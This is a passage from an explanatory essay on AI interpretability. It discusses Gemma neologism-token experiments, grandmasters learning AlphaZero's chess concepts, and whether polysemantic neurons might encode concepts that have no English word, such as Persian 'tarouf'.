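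The "diversity" word is a request for an answer unlike the earlier ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on general instructions and tested it on guessing a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so even with 100 guesses it finds a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Uniform random guessing would find the number 69% of the time with 10 guesses. With the word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied. This is better evidence of a learned concept than the length result, because the test was nothing like the training.

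A third word carried a concept from the model to people instead. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new version of "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for an "extremely" good answer in this new sense produced effusive writing that Gemma scored 3.8 on average. Requests for an "extremely not" good one produced answers that averaged 3.2, including a refusal to provide a recipe. Although the word had never appeared with "not" in training, it combined with ordinary English as Hewitt and colleagues had hoped. But the gap in scores is small, and people learned what the word meant by reading the answers, much as they would learn what a neuron does by steering it.

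### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Kim had already worked on a more demanding test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that became stronger than any person by playing only against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts and kept those that another AI system could learn and that seemed new to people, based on a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games.

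The students were four grandmasters who had all won a world championship title. The researchers measured each player's performance, then gave the players a fixed amount of time to study positions that illustrated the concepts, along with part of AlphaZero's search through possible moves. All four did better afterwards.

So people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a network. The study had only four players, though, and compared each with his or her own earlier results, so practice could explain part of the improvement. A control group that spent the same time on equally difficult positions with no concept in common would show how much. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's representations as a whole, so the study doesn't show that a single neuron has a meaning people can learn.

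### A foreign concept or no concept

Persian has the word "tarouf" for a ritual of courtesy. A shopkeeper may refuse payment, and the customer should insist on paying. A guest may turn down tea that he wants. English speakers can describe tarouf but have no single word for it. If a neuron responded to tarouf, an English speaker might list its triggers as shops, tea, compliments and people holding doors, and call it polysemantic, while a Persian speaker would see one concept. Similarly, a neuron for "gate" could seem polysemantic to a reader whose language has unrelated words for garden gates and vehicle gates.

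This weakens any count of polysemantic neurons that depends on readers' sense of what belongs together. But the same argument could be made for any neuron, because some imaginary language could have a word for cats, cars and pianos. Most such words can be ruled out because people learn real words quickly. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an online essay, points out that children often learn a word from a handful of examples, so they can't be considering every possible category. With just ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 kinds of object and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting them into two groups. A child who considered all of those ways would have to see every kind of object before knowing what the word covered.

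The essay proposes three conditions under which two minds can have the same concept without sharing any words. They must expect the same things of new examples, knowing the category must explain why its properties go together, and the category must still be recognisable when any one of those properties is missing. In a small test, an algorithm grouped about 150 irises twice, from different starting points. Knowing a flower's group in one run removed about 86% of the uncertainty about its group in the other.

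The second condition helps with mixtures. Knowing that a picture shows a cat or a car doesn't explain why whiskers and fur go together, because they still go together only in the cats. But "animal" fails in the same way, because beaks and feathers go together only in birds. The essay therefore allows the condition to hold for only some of the properties. Someone then has to find the properties that cats and cars share, which is how Cammarata arrived at his V shape.

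A more practical test is to teach people what activates the neuron while holding back one whole kind of example. Researchers could show people scenes with shops, tea and compliments that activate the neuron, along with similar scenes that don't, and then ask which doorway scenes activate it. If the neuron tracks tarouf, people who have understood it should predict these correctly. If it responds to an arbitrary mixture, the first three kinds of scene won't help them predict the fourth. A second group should learn a fake neuron, made by combining triggers from four unrelated neurons, to show how well people do by guessing.

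Success would be good evidence of a concept, but failure would be harder to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues note that people can learn only concepts close to what they already know, and Schut and colleagues chose champions as students for that reason. A beginner's failure to learn AlphaZero's ideas wouldn't show whether the ideas were real. Teaching another network the same lesson, with the same kind of example held back for testing, would help distinguish a concept that people can't yet learn from a neuron that doesn't represent a concept.
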